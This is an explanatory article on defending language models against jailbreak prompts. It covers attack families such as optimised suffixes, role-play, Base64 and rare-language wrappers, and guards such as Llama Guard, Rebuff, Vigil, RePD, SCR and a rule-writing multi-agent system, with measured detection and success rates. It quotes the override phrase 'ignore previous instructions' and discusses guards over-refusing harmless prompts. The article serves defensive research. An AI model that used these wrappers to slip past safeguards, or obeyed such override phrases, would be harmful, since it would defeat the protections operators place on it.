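# Detecting jailbreak prompts with memory of past attacks and multi-agent guards

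## Jailbreak prompts, guards and how detection is scored

A jailbreak prompt is an input worded to make a language model give help it should refuse. Developers train chat models to turn down requests for, say, malware or forged documents, and that training works fairly well when someone asks outright but less well when the request is disguised. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that the three models they tested gave no harmful answers to plainly worded harmful requests. After an attack tool rewrote the requests in an encrypted, code-like form, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 57% of the requests.

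Companies that deploy language models often add a guard, a second component that judges prompts or answers and can block them. The model that the guard protects is called the target model. Most guards consist of one trained classifier, which does not change until someone retrains it. Researchers have also tried two designs that work differently. One keeps a record of earlier attacks, called an attack memory, and consults it when a new prompt comes in. The other splits the guard's decision among several agents, which are language-model calls with their own roles and instructions.

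### The wrapper and the harmful topic

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in security research), give a compact definition. Start with a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to it and sends the result:

$$P_j = T(P_{harm})$$

The attack succeeds if the answer fulfils the intent of the original prompt. Xu and colleagues leave $P_j$ out of this check because the transformation can change the text so much that the intent is no longer obvious.

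$T$ adds a wrapper, which disguises the request without changing its harmful topic. As a harmless example, a bookshop's chatbot might have instructions never to reveal how detective novels end. A customer asks who the murderer is and gets a refusal. The customer then asks the chatbot to play a retired inspector dictating his memoirs, and the inspector names the culprit. The topic is the ending and the wrapper is the inspector. A customer could also use the inspector to find out what the shop pays its suppliers, or ask for the ending in Morse code instead.

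Hu and Hooi base their defence on this separation between wrapper and topic. Their system writes rules that describe the wrapper and omit the topic, so a rule learned from one attack also covers other requests in the same wrapper. A guard trained on topics can instead catch a request in any wrapper that leaves the topic recognisable.

Catalogues of wrappers disagree with one another. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) into seven largely different ones. A handful of families nonetheless turn up in test after test:

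- Optimised suffixes: a program searches for a string which, added to the request, makes a compliant answer more likely. The best-known method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses the internals of a model that the attacker can inspect, and its strings usually look like gibberish.
- Role-play: the prompt gives the model a persona without scruples, or sets the request inside a story.
- Splitting: an attack called DrAttack breaks the request into innocent-looking parts and leads the model to put them back together.
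- Encoding: the request arrives in a cipher or in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and the model decodes it.
- Rare languages: the attacker translates the request into a language such as Zulu, where safety training tends to be weaker.
- Code transformation: the request takes the form of a program for the model to complete.

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) tests its guard on GCG, DrAttack, Base64, Zulu, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, while PAIR uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite the prompt based on the target model's replies. *TERM* (2026), a more recent defence paper, still includes attacks that use personas, suffixes, ciphers and translation.

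Some families of jailbreak prompt work better than others on newer models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known persona prompts on GPT-4o. None worked on any of 100 harmful goals, while asking directly worked on seven. They suspect that developers have trained newer models against these fixed texts. The code-completion disguise, which was allowed more tries, still worked on 97 goals with GPT-4o and 24 with Claude Sonnet 4. A guard that does well against old persona prompts may therefore be blocking attacks that would have failed against the target model anyway.

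### Where a guard can sit

*SoK*, a survey of guards (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes a guard as a function that returns "allow" or "block". Its input can be the prompt, the target model's internal activity, or the finished answer. If the guard returns "block", the user receives a stock refusal. An attacker has to get past both the guard and the target model's safety training.

A guard in front of the model stops an attack before the model uses any computation on it. But it can check only the prompt, and a prompt in the style of DrAttack looks harmless. A guard behind the model has to wait for the answer, but the answer is usually easier to recognise as harmful, unless the attacker has also asked for it in code. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, notes that operators can also combine the two positions.

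Detection gives a verdict on whether a prompt is an attack, while steering makes the target model more likely to refuse by changing its input or how it generates its answer. Luo and Han put these in separate stages, with an input guard that blocks attacks and an input modification stage that rewrites the prompt or adds a safety instruction.

Hu and Hooi's system detects jailbreak prompts and also guides the target model's response. It first classifies the prompt by its wrapper, then picks a policy (hard refusal, soft refusal or allow) and adds it to the target model's instructions. The target model still writes the reply, so a low rate of harmful answers from such a system does not show how many attacks its detector recognised.

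### How a single-classifier guard works

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the usual historical example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general language model, meaning they continued its training on a small specialised dataset. They took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had gathered for research on harmlessness, and used a Llama model to generate both cooperative and refusing answers. In-house experts then labelled each item as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into six categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, three quarters of which were used for training.

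Llama Guard receives a list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the output is "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score, so an operator can choose the threshold for blocking a prompt. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

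The labels cover only a prompt's topic, not whether it used role-play or Base64. The classifier may well catch a prompt if its wrapper leaves the topic legible, but otherwise has little to work with. In Leng and colleagues' tests with attacks built for Mistral-7B, Llama Guard gave the right verdict on 78% of prompts with GCG suffixes, but on only 58% of Zulu prompts and 50% of Base64 prompts.

To close a gap like that, a developer has to collect and label examples of the new attack, retrain the guard and check that nothing else got worse. Leng and colleagues emphasize the computing this takes, but that seems overstated for a guard of this size, since Inan and colleagues trained for 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Finding and labelling the examples probably takes longer, and the old version keeps missing the attack until the new one is released. Meta repeated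 this process for later versions. According to the model page for *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta fine-tuned a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, for that version and covered eight languages, whereas the original training data was in English.

An operator can adapt Llama Guard without retraining it by rewriting the list of categories in its prompt. Inan and colleagues also tried adding two to four examples per category to the prompt, which raised the guard's score on a moderation test set from OpenAI from 0.847 to 0.872, where 1 is perfect. These examples are close to a small handmade memory, but Llama Guard has no procedure for adding to them as attacks come in.

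### A memory without agents, and agents without a memory

An attack memory stores knowledge about attacks outside the model's weights. The system adds an attack by writing one entry, which it can compare with the very next prompt. Hu and Hooi store short written rules, while Leng and colleagues' system, MAAG (Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard), stores numerical traces of both attack prompts and harmless ones.

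Using several agents addresses a different weakness. A single classifier gives its verdict in one pass, and nothing checks it. With several agents, one can work out what the user wants while another decides whether answering would cause harm.

Memory of past attacks and multi-agent guards can be used separately. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested a memory without agents. Their detector stores known jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts in a database, then classifies a new prompt by its closest stored examples. Hu and Hooi describe AutoDefense, a 2024 system, as a set of agents that analyse intent and judge responses but treat each interaction independently, so the system doesn't get better at handling an attack after seeing it before.

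Both MAAG and Hu and Hooi's system combine a memory with agents, so it is hard to tell from their headline results which component is responsible for the performance. Hu and Hooi describe the memory as their contribution and the agents only as its implementation.

### Embeddings, hidden states and cosine similarity

A memory of past attacks helps only if the guard can detect that a new prompt resembles an old one. Exact matching fails when the attacker changes a few words, so many systems instead compare lists of numbers that represent the prompts.

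An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar lists. The four embedding models in Galinkin and Sablotny's study output between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a language model computes at a given layer while reading the prompt. MAAG uses the hidden state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), when the model has processed the whole prompt. Reading hidden states requires access to that model's internals, while embeddings can come from a separate model and so don't require access to the target model.

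The usual measure of resemblance between two such lists $x$ and $y$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides this sum by the lengths of the lists, seen as arrows, so that only their direction counts. The result lies between −1 and 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the result is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the result is exactly 1, although (6, 8) is farther from (3, 4) in straight-line distance than (4, 3) is. Galinkin and Sablotny got very poor results with straight-line distance and switched to the cosine.

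A high cosine similarity means that two prompts are alike in the features the model encodes, which could be the wrapper, the topic or just the tone.

### Scoring a guard

Suppose that a test puts 1,000 prompts to a guard, 100 attacks and 900 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
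| Harmless prompts | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the guard flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, and F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that stays low if either of them is low:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{80}{100}=0.80 \qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}=\frac{45}{900}=0.05$$

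$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{80}{125}=0.64 \qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.71$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 93.5% here, but a guard that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. Galinkin and Sablotny, whose data contain about ten ordinary prompts for every jailbreak prompt, report F1 for this reason.

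F1 can also mislead, because precision depends on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts in the test. With 100 attacks and 9,900 harmless prompts, and both rates unchanged, the same guard flags 80 attacks and 495 harmless prompts. Precision falls to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24. If the test has no harmless prompts, precision is 1 whenever the guard flags anything, and F1 depends only on the detection rate.

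A single score can also obscure the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. On Galinkin and Sablotny's own test set, their best trained classifier had an F1 of 0.83 and their best memory 0.79. Yet the memory caught 88% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 78% for the classifier. Its false alarm rate was also higher, at 3.1% compared with 0.9%. The better guard depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and how many false alarms the operator can accept.

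These figures measure only the guard. The attack success rate also depends on the target model, because it is the share of attacks that still draw a harmful answer from the defended model. In the table, the guard misses 20 attacks, or 20%. If the target model refuses 12 of them, the attack success rate is 8%.

The way harmful answers are identified can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Hu and Hooi used two methods. The first looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. The second has another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the harm from 1 to 10 and counts ratings of 7 and above. For a story-based attack on the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, the first method gave a success rate of 78% and the second 14.6%. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) favors the stricter approach, under which an answer must be relevant to the attacker's aim and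 detailed enough to be useful.

The attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. Luo and Han count a goal as achieved if any of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. By this measure, harmful requests with no jailbreak wrapper succeeded against Vicuna, an older open model, on 58% of goals with five tries and 94% with 36.

Guards can also over-refuse, meaning they refuse harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests. A typical example is a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A guard can have a false-alarm rate near zero on everyday questions and still block many of these prompts, so test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench collect them.

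## Comparing a prompt with stored attack prompts

The simplest attack memory is a list of known attack prompts plus a rule for deciding when a new prompt is close enough to one of them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which comes to five steps:

1. Collect attack prompts from public repositories, research datasets and exercises in which testers attack their own system.
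2. Turn each prompt into an embedding and store it with a label in a vector database, a kind of database that finds similar lists of numbers quickly.
3. When a user's prompt arrives, embed it with the same model.
4. Find the stored entries nearest to it.
5. Flag the prompt if the similarity reaches a threshold.

With $e$ for the embedding model, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the stored attacks and $\tau$ for the threshold, the guard flags a prompt $p$ when

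$$\max_i\ \cos\big(e(p),\,e(a_i)\big)\ \ge\ \tau$$

Some tools use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, and flag a prompt when the distance falls below a threshold. The stored attacks and new prompts have to be embedded with the same model, because two models give the same text unrelated lists of numbers. An operator who switches models therefore has to embed the whole store again. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes MAAG as running the same kind of search over hidden states.

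The documentation of Vigil, an open-source tool, includes a sample lookup for the prompt "Ignore previous instructions". The store holds that exact text, at a distance of 0.000003. The next closest entries are "Ignore earlier instructions" at 0.032 and "Ignore preceding instructions" at 0.071. These are easy cases because each reworded entry differs from the prompt by one word.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* says the method catches reworded attacks, works across languages and can take in new attacks without retraining. Whether the guard catches an attack depends on the embedding model and the threshold, and real tools have done worse in tests than the paper's description suggests.

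### Rebuff and Vigil

Two open-source tools from 2023, Rebuff and Vigil, made the technique available to developers. Both mainly targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides an application's own instructions, for example to make a customer-service bot print its confidential setup. The tools overlap with jailbreak guards because many wrappers work for both kinds of attack.

Rebuff came first, and Plushcap's *Rebuff* (2023), a summary of the launch post, dates it to 14 May 2023. According to its own page, Rebuff has four layers: a filter based on rules of thumb, a language model that judges the prompt, a vector database of earlier attacks, and canary tokens.

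Rebuff uses canary tokens to add new attacks to its database without human labeling. A canary token is a random string that Rebuff adds to the application's instructions, where users have no reason to see it. If the string appears in an answer, the model has leaked its instructions, and Rebuff treats the prompt that caused the leak as an attack. It embeds and stores that prompt so that similar prompts will match next time.

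This catches only attacks that leak a canary. A jailbreak prompt can get a model to explain how to forge documents without leaking one, and in that case Rebuff adds nothing to its memory.

Vigil relies on agreement between its scanners, which include the vector lookup, handwritten text patterns, a trained classifier and a comparison of the prompt with the response. Help Net Security's *Vigil* reports that the tool can add a detected prompt to its database when enough scanners match. This works for any type of attack the scanners recognise, but it mostly stores attacks that the guard already catches. A new entry helps only if a later variant gets past the other scanners and still resembles the stored prompt. Both tools can also store a harmless prompt by mistake, or one that an attacker has planted.

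Neither project got much beyond the experimental stage. Rebuff's page describes it as a prototype, and Vigil's creator, Adam Swanda, told Help Net Security that he meant it more as a demonstration than for direct use in production. According to Cankurt's *Rebuff*, the tool's last release was in January 2024, and its developer, Protect AI, archived the project on 16 May 2025. The company had moved its work on prompt injection to another tool, LLM Guard, which it has since archived too. About a year after Rebuff was archived, RepositoryStats' *vigil llm* listed an alpha version from 31 December 2023 as Vigil's latest release.

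### Three prompts and one threshold

Suppose that a memory holds a single attack. It casts the model as the props master on a crime film and asks how to forge a passport. Three new prompts arrive, with these invented similarity scores:

| New prompt | Right verdict | Similarity | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The props master again, reworded, still about the passport | Block | 0.93 | Block | Block | Block |
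| The props master, now asked for working malware | Block | 0.74 | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| "How do border officers spot a forged passport?" | Allow | 0.83 | Allow | Block (wrong) | Block (wrong) |

No threshold classifies all three prompts correctly, because the harmless question scores higher than the malware request. The embedding in this example gives more weight to the topic than to the wrapper, so a harmless question about forged passports scores high against a stored attack on the same topic. With a threshold of 0.90, the guard raises no false alarm here and catches the reworded attack, but it misses the wrapper when the attacker changes the topic.

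An embedding that gave more weight to the wrapper might reverse the scores of the malware request and the border question. A threshold of 0.80 would then classify all three prompts correctly. But that threshold might also block a screenwriter who wants ordinary dialogue for a props master.

A guard can also store harmless prompts alongside the attacks and give each new prompt the label of its nearest neighbour, so it needs no fixed threshold. If the store includes a harmless question about passport security, the border question will probably be closest to that and pass. But the malware request could be closest to a harmless question about malware and pass too.

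It is hard to say in general how much weight real embeddings give to the topic. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) studied a trained detector that takes individual token embeddings as input. In persona and role-play attacks, the words of the wrapper contributed less to the verdict than the words of the harmful request. But the detector learned during training which features to rely on, while a plain lookup compares whole embeddings as they are. The finding makes the problem in the table plausible for lookups but does not show how common it is.

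### Lookup against classifiers on the same embeddings

Two sets of measurements from 2024 show how lookups performed against the attacks of that period. Both used GPT-3.5, one as a competing detector and the other as the model under attack, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

Galinkin and Sablotny used 1,580 jailbreak prompts and 15,505 ordinary ones, and held back a fifth of the data for testing. Their lookup found the 1, 3, 5 or 10 nearest stored prompts and averaged their votes, counting jailbreak prompts as positive and ordinary prompts as negative. The versions with one and ten neighbours did best. Going from one neighbour to ten lowered the detection rate slightly, to 87.4%, and raised the false-alarm rate to 4.1%, perhaps because there were so many ordinary prompts that they made up many of the ten neighbours.

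Their best classifier had fewer false alarms than the lookup but missed more attacks. It also used a different embedding model. A small neural network using the lookup's embeddings, from NV-Embed-v1, caught 86.9% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The lookup caught 88.0% with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. These results are much closer, so a good part of the original gap may come from the embeddings.

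Galinkin and Sablotny also filled the database only once and never added newly discovered attacks, so their test did not measure the main advantage of a memory, which is that it is easy to extend.

They tested two of their classifiers on outside data, but not the lookup. Their best classifier caught 96% of the jailbreak prompts in JailbreakHub, a collection from online forums and chat groups, but only 19% of those in ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot. Most of the training data came from the same research project as JailbreakHub, so overlap between the two may explain part of the high score on JailbreakHub. A lookup would probably have done poorly on ToxicChat too, since it can match only prompts that resemble its entries.

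### Measured detection rates of Vigil and Rebuff

In a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions*, Gakh (2024) tested Vigil, Rebuff and LLM Guard on 5,081 attacks and 50 harmless prompts. Every attack was designed to make a document assistant reveal its instructions. Gakh wrote a few templates and created variations by swapping in synonyms. Some variations opened with "ignore previous instructions", some contained long runs of repeated characters, and some used leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. Gakh included only attacks that had worked on the assistant.

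Gakh loaded both vector databases with the same two public sets of attack prompts. These contained variations on "ignore previous instructions" and on role-play, but no leetspeak and no repeated characters. The following percentages and counts are calculated from the totals in the thesis:

| Guard | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil's lookup, distance below 0.20 | 96.8% | 7 |
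| Vigil's lookup, distance below 0.17 | 81.5% | 0 |
| Rebuff's lookup, similarity above 0.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Rebuff's lookup, similarity above 0.831 | 83.1% | 0 |
| Vigil, all scanners | 82.0% | 0 |
| Rebuff, all scanners | 98.6% | 22 |

Changing Vigil's threshold by 0.03 removed all seven false alarms but let through another 15% of the attacks. The default thresholds were worse. Vigil's default was a distance of 0.4, equivalent to a similarity of 0.6. Gakh found this far too loose in manual trials, and it would have raised many false alarms. Rebuff's default was a similarity of 0.9, which caught no attacks.

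The margin between attacks and harmless prompts was also very small. In Rebuff's lookup, the highest score for a harmless prompt was 0.823, and the lowest for an attack with a plain "ignore previous instructions" opening was 0.839. Gakh set the threshold halfway between these scores and tested it on the same 50 harmless prompts used to set it, so the absence of false alarms is unsurprising.

With these tuned thresholds, both lookups caught every attack with the plain "ignore" opening. When Gakh added leetspeak, Vigil's lookup caught 81% and Rebuff's 84%. With leetspeak and repeated characters together, the rates fell to 64% and 71%. Both lookups did best on attacks that were already in the store. The attacks were synonym variants of a few templates, so a more varied set could well have been harder to catch.

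Gakh recommends storing examples of each disguise and recalculating the threshold whenever the database grows. That makes sense, but it makes updates more laborious, because although a new entry takes only moments to write, checking the threshold requires a decent collection of harmless prompts.

Rebuff's automatic updates would have been of little use here, because in their original form, Rebuff's canary check caught only one of the leaks and Vigil's caught none. The models usually repeated their instructions without the random string. Moving the string into the middle of the instructions raised Rebuff's detection rate to about half, but left Vigil's close to zero. Gakh suspects that the symbols around Vigil's string made it look like a comment to leave out. Gakh had switched off automatic storage in both tools, so the thesis doesn't show how their memories would have changed over time.

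Rebuff blocks a prompt if any of its scanners flags it, which explains both its high detection rate and its 22 false alarms. Its F1 score was still 0.99 because the test contained so few harmless prompts.

Vigil's result depends more on how it combines the scanners. Under the rule Gakh applied, a prompt is flagged only if both the lookup and the trained classifier flag it, or if another scanner does. Gakh tried a newer version of the classifier, which by itself caught 99.8% of the attacks and flagged four harmless prompts. Requiring the lookup to flag the prompt too removed those false alarms but lowered the detection rate to 82%. On these attacks, then, retraining the classifier helped more than consulting the memory.

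### Giving the retrieved attack to the model

A lookup can retrieve the nearest stored attack and add it as an example to the prompt of a language model, which then judges the request. This needs no similarity threshold, because the system always retrieves an attack and the model can ignore it if it isn't relevant. However, the result then depends on how well the model uses the example.

Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, store jailbreak templates, meaning wrappers with the harmful question taken out. When a prompt arrives, RePD goes through these steps:

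1. It finds the stored template most similar to the prompt.
2. It puts a randomly chosen question into that template, producing a complete example attack.
3. It shows the target model how to take the example apart into template and question.
4. It asks the model to do the same with the user's prompt, state the real question first and then answer, refusing if the answer would be harmful.

In the props-master example, the stored template would contain the film set and the persona but not the passport. RePD shows the model this wrapper around an unrelated question, as an example of where to find the request. The same template can therefore be reused when the topic changes, provided that the search finds it. Hu and Hooi's system generalizes further by storing a written rule about the method instead of the text.

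Wang and colleagues also tested the instruction to state the real question without any retrieved example, which shows what the memory adds. In their table, retrieval lowered the attack success rate from 34% to 12% for Vicuna-7B and from 22% to 6% for Llama-2-7B, both older open models. The paper's text gives different figures, with drops from 54% to 31% for Vicuna and from 45% to 25% for Llama. Both sets of figures show that retrieval helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

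Attacks whose templates were missing from the store succeeded somewhat more often than stored ones, though still less than 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the instruction, because having to state the question helps the model even when the example doesn't fit. A low success rate on new attacks therefore doesn't necessarily show that the retrieval generalises well.

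Retrieval caused few extra false alarms on harmless prompts in these tests. The false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 5% for Vicuna-7B and changed by at most two percentage points for the other models. But the harmless prompts were 200 one-sentence questions that ChatGPT had written to be plainly innocent, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. A version that gives the two tasks to separate agents did better on both attacks and harmless prompts but took about twice as long.

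### How many examples a new attack needs

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, store attacks together with suitable refusals. Their system, SCR, starts with 50,000 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When someone identifies a new attack $a$, SCR applies it to a set of harmful requests $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and adds the pairs

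$$c_j=\big[a(p_j),\,r_j\big]$$

where $r_j$ is a safe response from another model to the undisguised request $p_j$. For each user prompt, SCR retrieves the most similar pairs, usually four, and puts them before the prompt as examples of what the target model shouldn't help with. It does this for harmless prompts too.

In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues found that four suitable examples in the prompt brought the average attack success rate below 10%. They also tested how many examples of an attack the store must contain for the search to find them. They varied the size of the store from 500 to 50,000 entries and checked whether the four retrieved examples belonged to the right attack. For two of the three attacks, they almost always did, even with only 8 to 16 examples of the attack in the store. The match was less reliable for prompts translated into Marathi, partly because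 the store already held other multilingual prompts.

The search found the right wrapper among tens of thousands of harmful requests, many of which must have shared a topic with the new prompt. This seems to contradict the idea that embeddings mainly track the topic, but most of those requests had no wrapper, so the few wrapped examples stood out. A store full of similar role-play prompts would be a harder test. Length may also matter, since a long wrapper around a short request makes up most of the text.

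For the main test, Chen and colleagues stored 100 examples of each attack and used different prompts for evaluation. Skeleton Key, one of the three attacks, persuades a model to attach a warning to a harmful answer instead of refusing. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and hides it inside another task. These are the average success rates across Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

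| Attack | No defence | Same refusal examples every time | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval clearly beats a fixed set of examples against Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM. But Skeleton Key still gets through a fifth of the time, and nearly a third of the time on Qwen2.5. The search reliably found Skeleton Key examples in the earlier experiment, so the model probably received the right examples and complied anyway. Storing more attacks won't fix that, but a separate guard that blocks the prompt might.

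SCR also helped against attacks with no dedicated examples in the store. The success rate of reused GCG suffixes fell from 34.9% to 2.5%, and that of PAIR fell from 33.3% to 15.9%. The suffix attack leaves the harmful request readable, so retrieving plain requests on the same topic may be enough. PAIR keeps rewriting the prompt, so less of it matches the stored examples.

Chen and colleagues call the overhead manageable. On a set of exam questions, adding four retrieved examples raised the total running time by about two thirds, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The embedding model also needed 29 gigabytes of graphics memory, almost as much as the target model itself. This memory requirement would matter less to an operator who already runs a large embedding model.

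Average scores on exam questions and school mathematics barely changed, and scores on programming tasks rose slightly. None of these tasks resembles a harmful request, so the results don't show whether SCR makes a model refuse the border question about forged passports. It might, because the search would probably return four refusals about forged documents and place them right before the question.

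JailDAM, a detector for models that process both images and text, does not require a collection of past attacks. Its memory holds descriptions of unsafe content based on a written policy, and it updates these descriptions during use. It could therefore recognise harmful material disguised in a way that nobody has recorded. Its tests used jailbreaks against image-and-text models, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would handle text-only wrappers.

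## Storing rules about attack methods

The written rules in Hu and Hooi's system are meant to catch attacks that reuse a wrapper with a new topic, which a lookup misses.

### Why one rule can cover many topics

An attacker with $m$ wrappers and $n$ harmful requests can produce $m \times n$ prompts, but a guard that recognises the wrappers needs only about $m$ rules. Hu and Hooi used four attack methods and the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, which combine to give 2,080 prompts. Four good rules could in principle cover all of these prompts, and the same rules would also apply to requests outside AdvBench.

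A rule about an attack method works only if the guard can recognise the method from the prompt alone, attackers keep reusing it, and harmless prompts rarely use it. Harmless prompts are probably rare in home-made ciphers, but novelists and teachers often use role-play. Because a rule against role-play leaves out the topic, the guard also needs some check on what the user is asking for.

Summarising an attack in words also loses detail. The model that writes the rule may make it too broad ("the request uses fiction") or too narrow ("the request contains five nested stories"). If the system keeps only the rule, nobody can later compare it with the original prompt or use that prompt to write a better rule. Some wrappers are hard to put into words. For example, there is little to record about a GCG suffix beyond the fact that the prompt ends in gibberish.

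An operator can read a rule and correct or delete it, which is much harder with an embedding. The memory also doesn't have to contain harmful material. Hu and Hooi instruct the rule-writing model to leave out the wording of the request and any tools, commands or code.

### How the system uses and writes rules

Each rule has the form:

$$[\text{label}=L]\quad \text{If the request uses } P,\ \text{then } D.$$

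$L$ is a short name for the attack method, $P$ describes the wrapper and $D$ sets out the refusal. In one of Hu and Hooi's examples, $L$ is "roleplay-nested-persona", $P$ describes requests that use layers of role-play characters to get harmful instructions, and $D$ instructs the target model to refuse and give no step-by-step content.

The memory starts empty. For each prompt, the system goes through six steps:

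1. A language model reads the prompt and the labels already in memory. It returns an existing label, "other" if the wrapper fits none of them, or "benign" if it finds no wrapper.
2. The system retrieves at most two rules. It looks for rules with the same label, then asks a language model which rules describe a similar method, and finally falls back on shared keywords. Prompts labelled "benign" skip this step.
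3. A policy agent chooses between hard refusal, soft refusal and allow. It uses hard refusal for high-risk requests, such as decoding a hidden harmful request, and soft refusal when the risk seems lower. If rules conflict, the strictest policy applies. If there are no rules to apply, the policy is "allow".
4. The target model replies with the policy added to its instructions. Under hard refusal, it must begin with a fixed apology, stay below 80 words and ignore any demand to avoid refusal phrases.
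5. A judge, which is another language-model call, rates the harm in the reply from 1 to 10. A rating of 7 or more counts as a successful attack.
6. If the attack succeeded and its label isn't "benign", a model writes a rule about the wrapper. A prompt labelled "other" also gets a new label. The system discards rules that duplicate the meaning of existing ones and keeps at most four per label.

The judge inside the system uses the same model as the other agents, while GPT-4o-mini scores the experiments. Both follow the same scoring instructions, but the system doesn't learn from GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which determine the reported results.

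In the published procedure, the judge's verdict affects only the memory, so the system returns the reply to the user even if the judge has rated it harmful. An operator could withhold these replies to prevent many attacks from succeeding even the first time, but users would then have to wait for the judge.

### From a first success to a later refusal

If the memory is empty when the props-master prompt about forging a passport arrives, the labeller detects a disguise but has no stored labels to choose from, so it returns "other". There are also no rules to retrieve, so the policy is "allow" and the target model explains how to forge the passport.

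The judge rates the answer 9. The system then writes a rule labeled "film-crew-persona": if the request gives the model a film job that calls for realistic props, refuse to provide working instructions.

Later, another user sends the props-master prompt with a request for malware. The labeller returns "film-crew-persona", the system retrieves the rule and the policy agent chooses hard refusal. The harmless question about border officers has no wrapper, so the labeller returns "benign" and the target model answers it. The lookup could not catch the malware prompt without also blocking the border question.

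A screenwriter's request for dialogue for a props master is harder to handle. The labeller is instructed to classify format, not topic, so it may give this prompt the same label as the attacks. The policy agent receives the request as well as the rule and can still return "allow", but whether the screenwriter gets the dialogue then depends on that one decision.

An attacker might also replace the props master with a museum curator who needs a convincing replica. If the labeller returns "other", the system may still find the film rule when it compares methods. If it doesn't, the attack can succeed again, and the system then writes another rule.

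### Results from an empty memory

For each attack method, Hu and Hooi ran a cold-start stream, in which the memory started empty and the attacks arrived one after another. The results include attacks that succeeded before the system had a suitable rule.

The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. In each pair, the first rate is based on stock refusal phrases and the second on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. AegisLLM, like AutoDefense, coordinates several agents but keeps no record between prompts.

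| Attack | No defence | AutoDefense | AegisLLM | Hu and Hooi's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 78.0 / 14.6 | 20.5 / 8.3 | 9 / 1 | 4.1 / 3.5 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted code) | 98.0 / 57.0 | 45.1 / 18.3 | 16 / 4 | 4.5 / 1.4 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and nested tasks) | 97.0 / 27.0 | 42.5 / 10.2 | 21 / 2 | 2.5 / 1.1 |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 96.0 / 30.4 | 44.5 / 18.0 | 61 / 1 | 1.0 / 0.4 |

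The refusal-phrase measure favours Hu and Hooi's system, because its hard refusals always begin with "I'm sorry", which is on the list of phrases. The list also includes "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so the measure can wrongly count other answers as refusals. Hu and Hooi treat the GPT-4o-mini ratings as their main measure.

By that measure, their system clearly beats AutoDefense, but it leads AegisLLM only slightly on three attacks and trails it on DeepInception. A memory may therefore add little to well-designed agents that handle each prompt separately, at least for these attacks on Qwen2.5-7B.

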